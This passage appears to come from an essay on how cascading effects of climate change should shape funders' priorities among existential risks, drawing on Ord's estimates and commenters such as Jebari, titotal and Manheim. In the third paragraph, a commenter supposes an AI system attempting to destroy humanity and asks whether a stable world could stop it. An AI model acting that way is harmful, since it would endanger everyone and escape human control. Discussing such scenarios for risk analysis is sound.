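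How much cascades should change a funder's priorities depends on how they combine with direct risks. Suppose one hazard has a direct risk of 3% and another has one of 0.01%, which makes the first 300 times as large. If cascades double both risks, the ratio stays at 300. If they add one percentage point to each, the first risk is still larger, but only about four times as large. A funder who had given almost nothing to the second hazard might then decide to work on both, especially if the second has cheaper solutions. The order changes only if cascades add much more to the smaller risk, and measured ratios of indirect to direct losses vary enough to make this possible.

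In a comment under the talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari suggested that severe warming could be a "universal stressor" that makes famine, institutional decay, war and disease more likely while leaving fewer resources to deal with each of them. Small increases in many risks could add up. If climate change raised Ord's one-in-six total by a twentieth, it would add about 0.8 percentage points, eight times his estimate of the risk that climate change would cause a catastrophe directly.

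More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, so the result depends on whether climate change affects that part too. One commenter, titotal, argued that an AI system's attempt to destroy humanity could fail, and that a peaceful and well-prepared world would be more likely to stop it than one weakened by war and famine. Another, Manheim, replied that such a world would not be materially better placed against a system far more capable than humans. If he is right and AI risk stays the same, the climate contribution falls from 0.8 points to about 0.3. However, *Systemic Cascading Risks* suggests that a less stable world might develop AI more recklessly, so climate change could still raise AI risk before any such system exists.

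Futerman told Halstead that he also worries about AI, biological threats and many other things, and that he means the approach to apply to all of them. He did not claim that cascades make climate change the most important risk. Cascades may therefore affect how people work on a risk more often than which risk they put first. A funder who still ranks engineered pandemics above climate change might pay for spare hospital capacity as well as laboratory controls, because that capacity would also help after a heatwave or a war.
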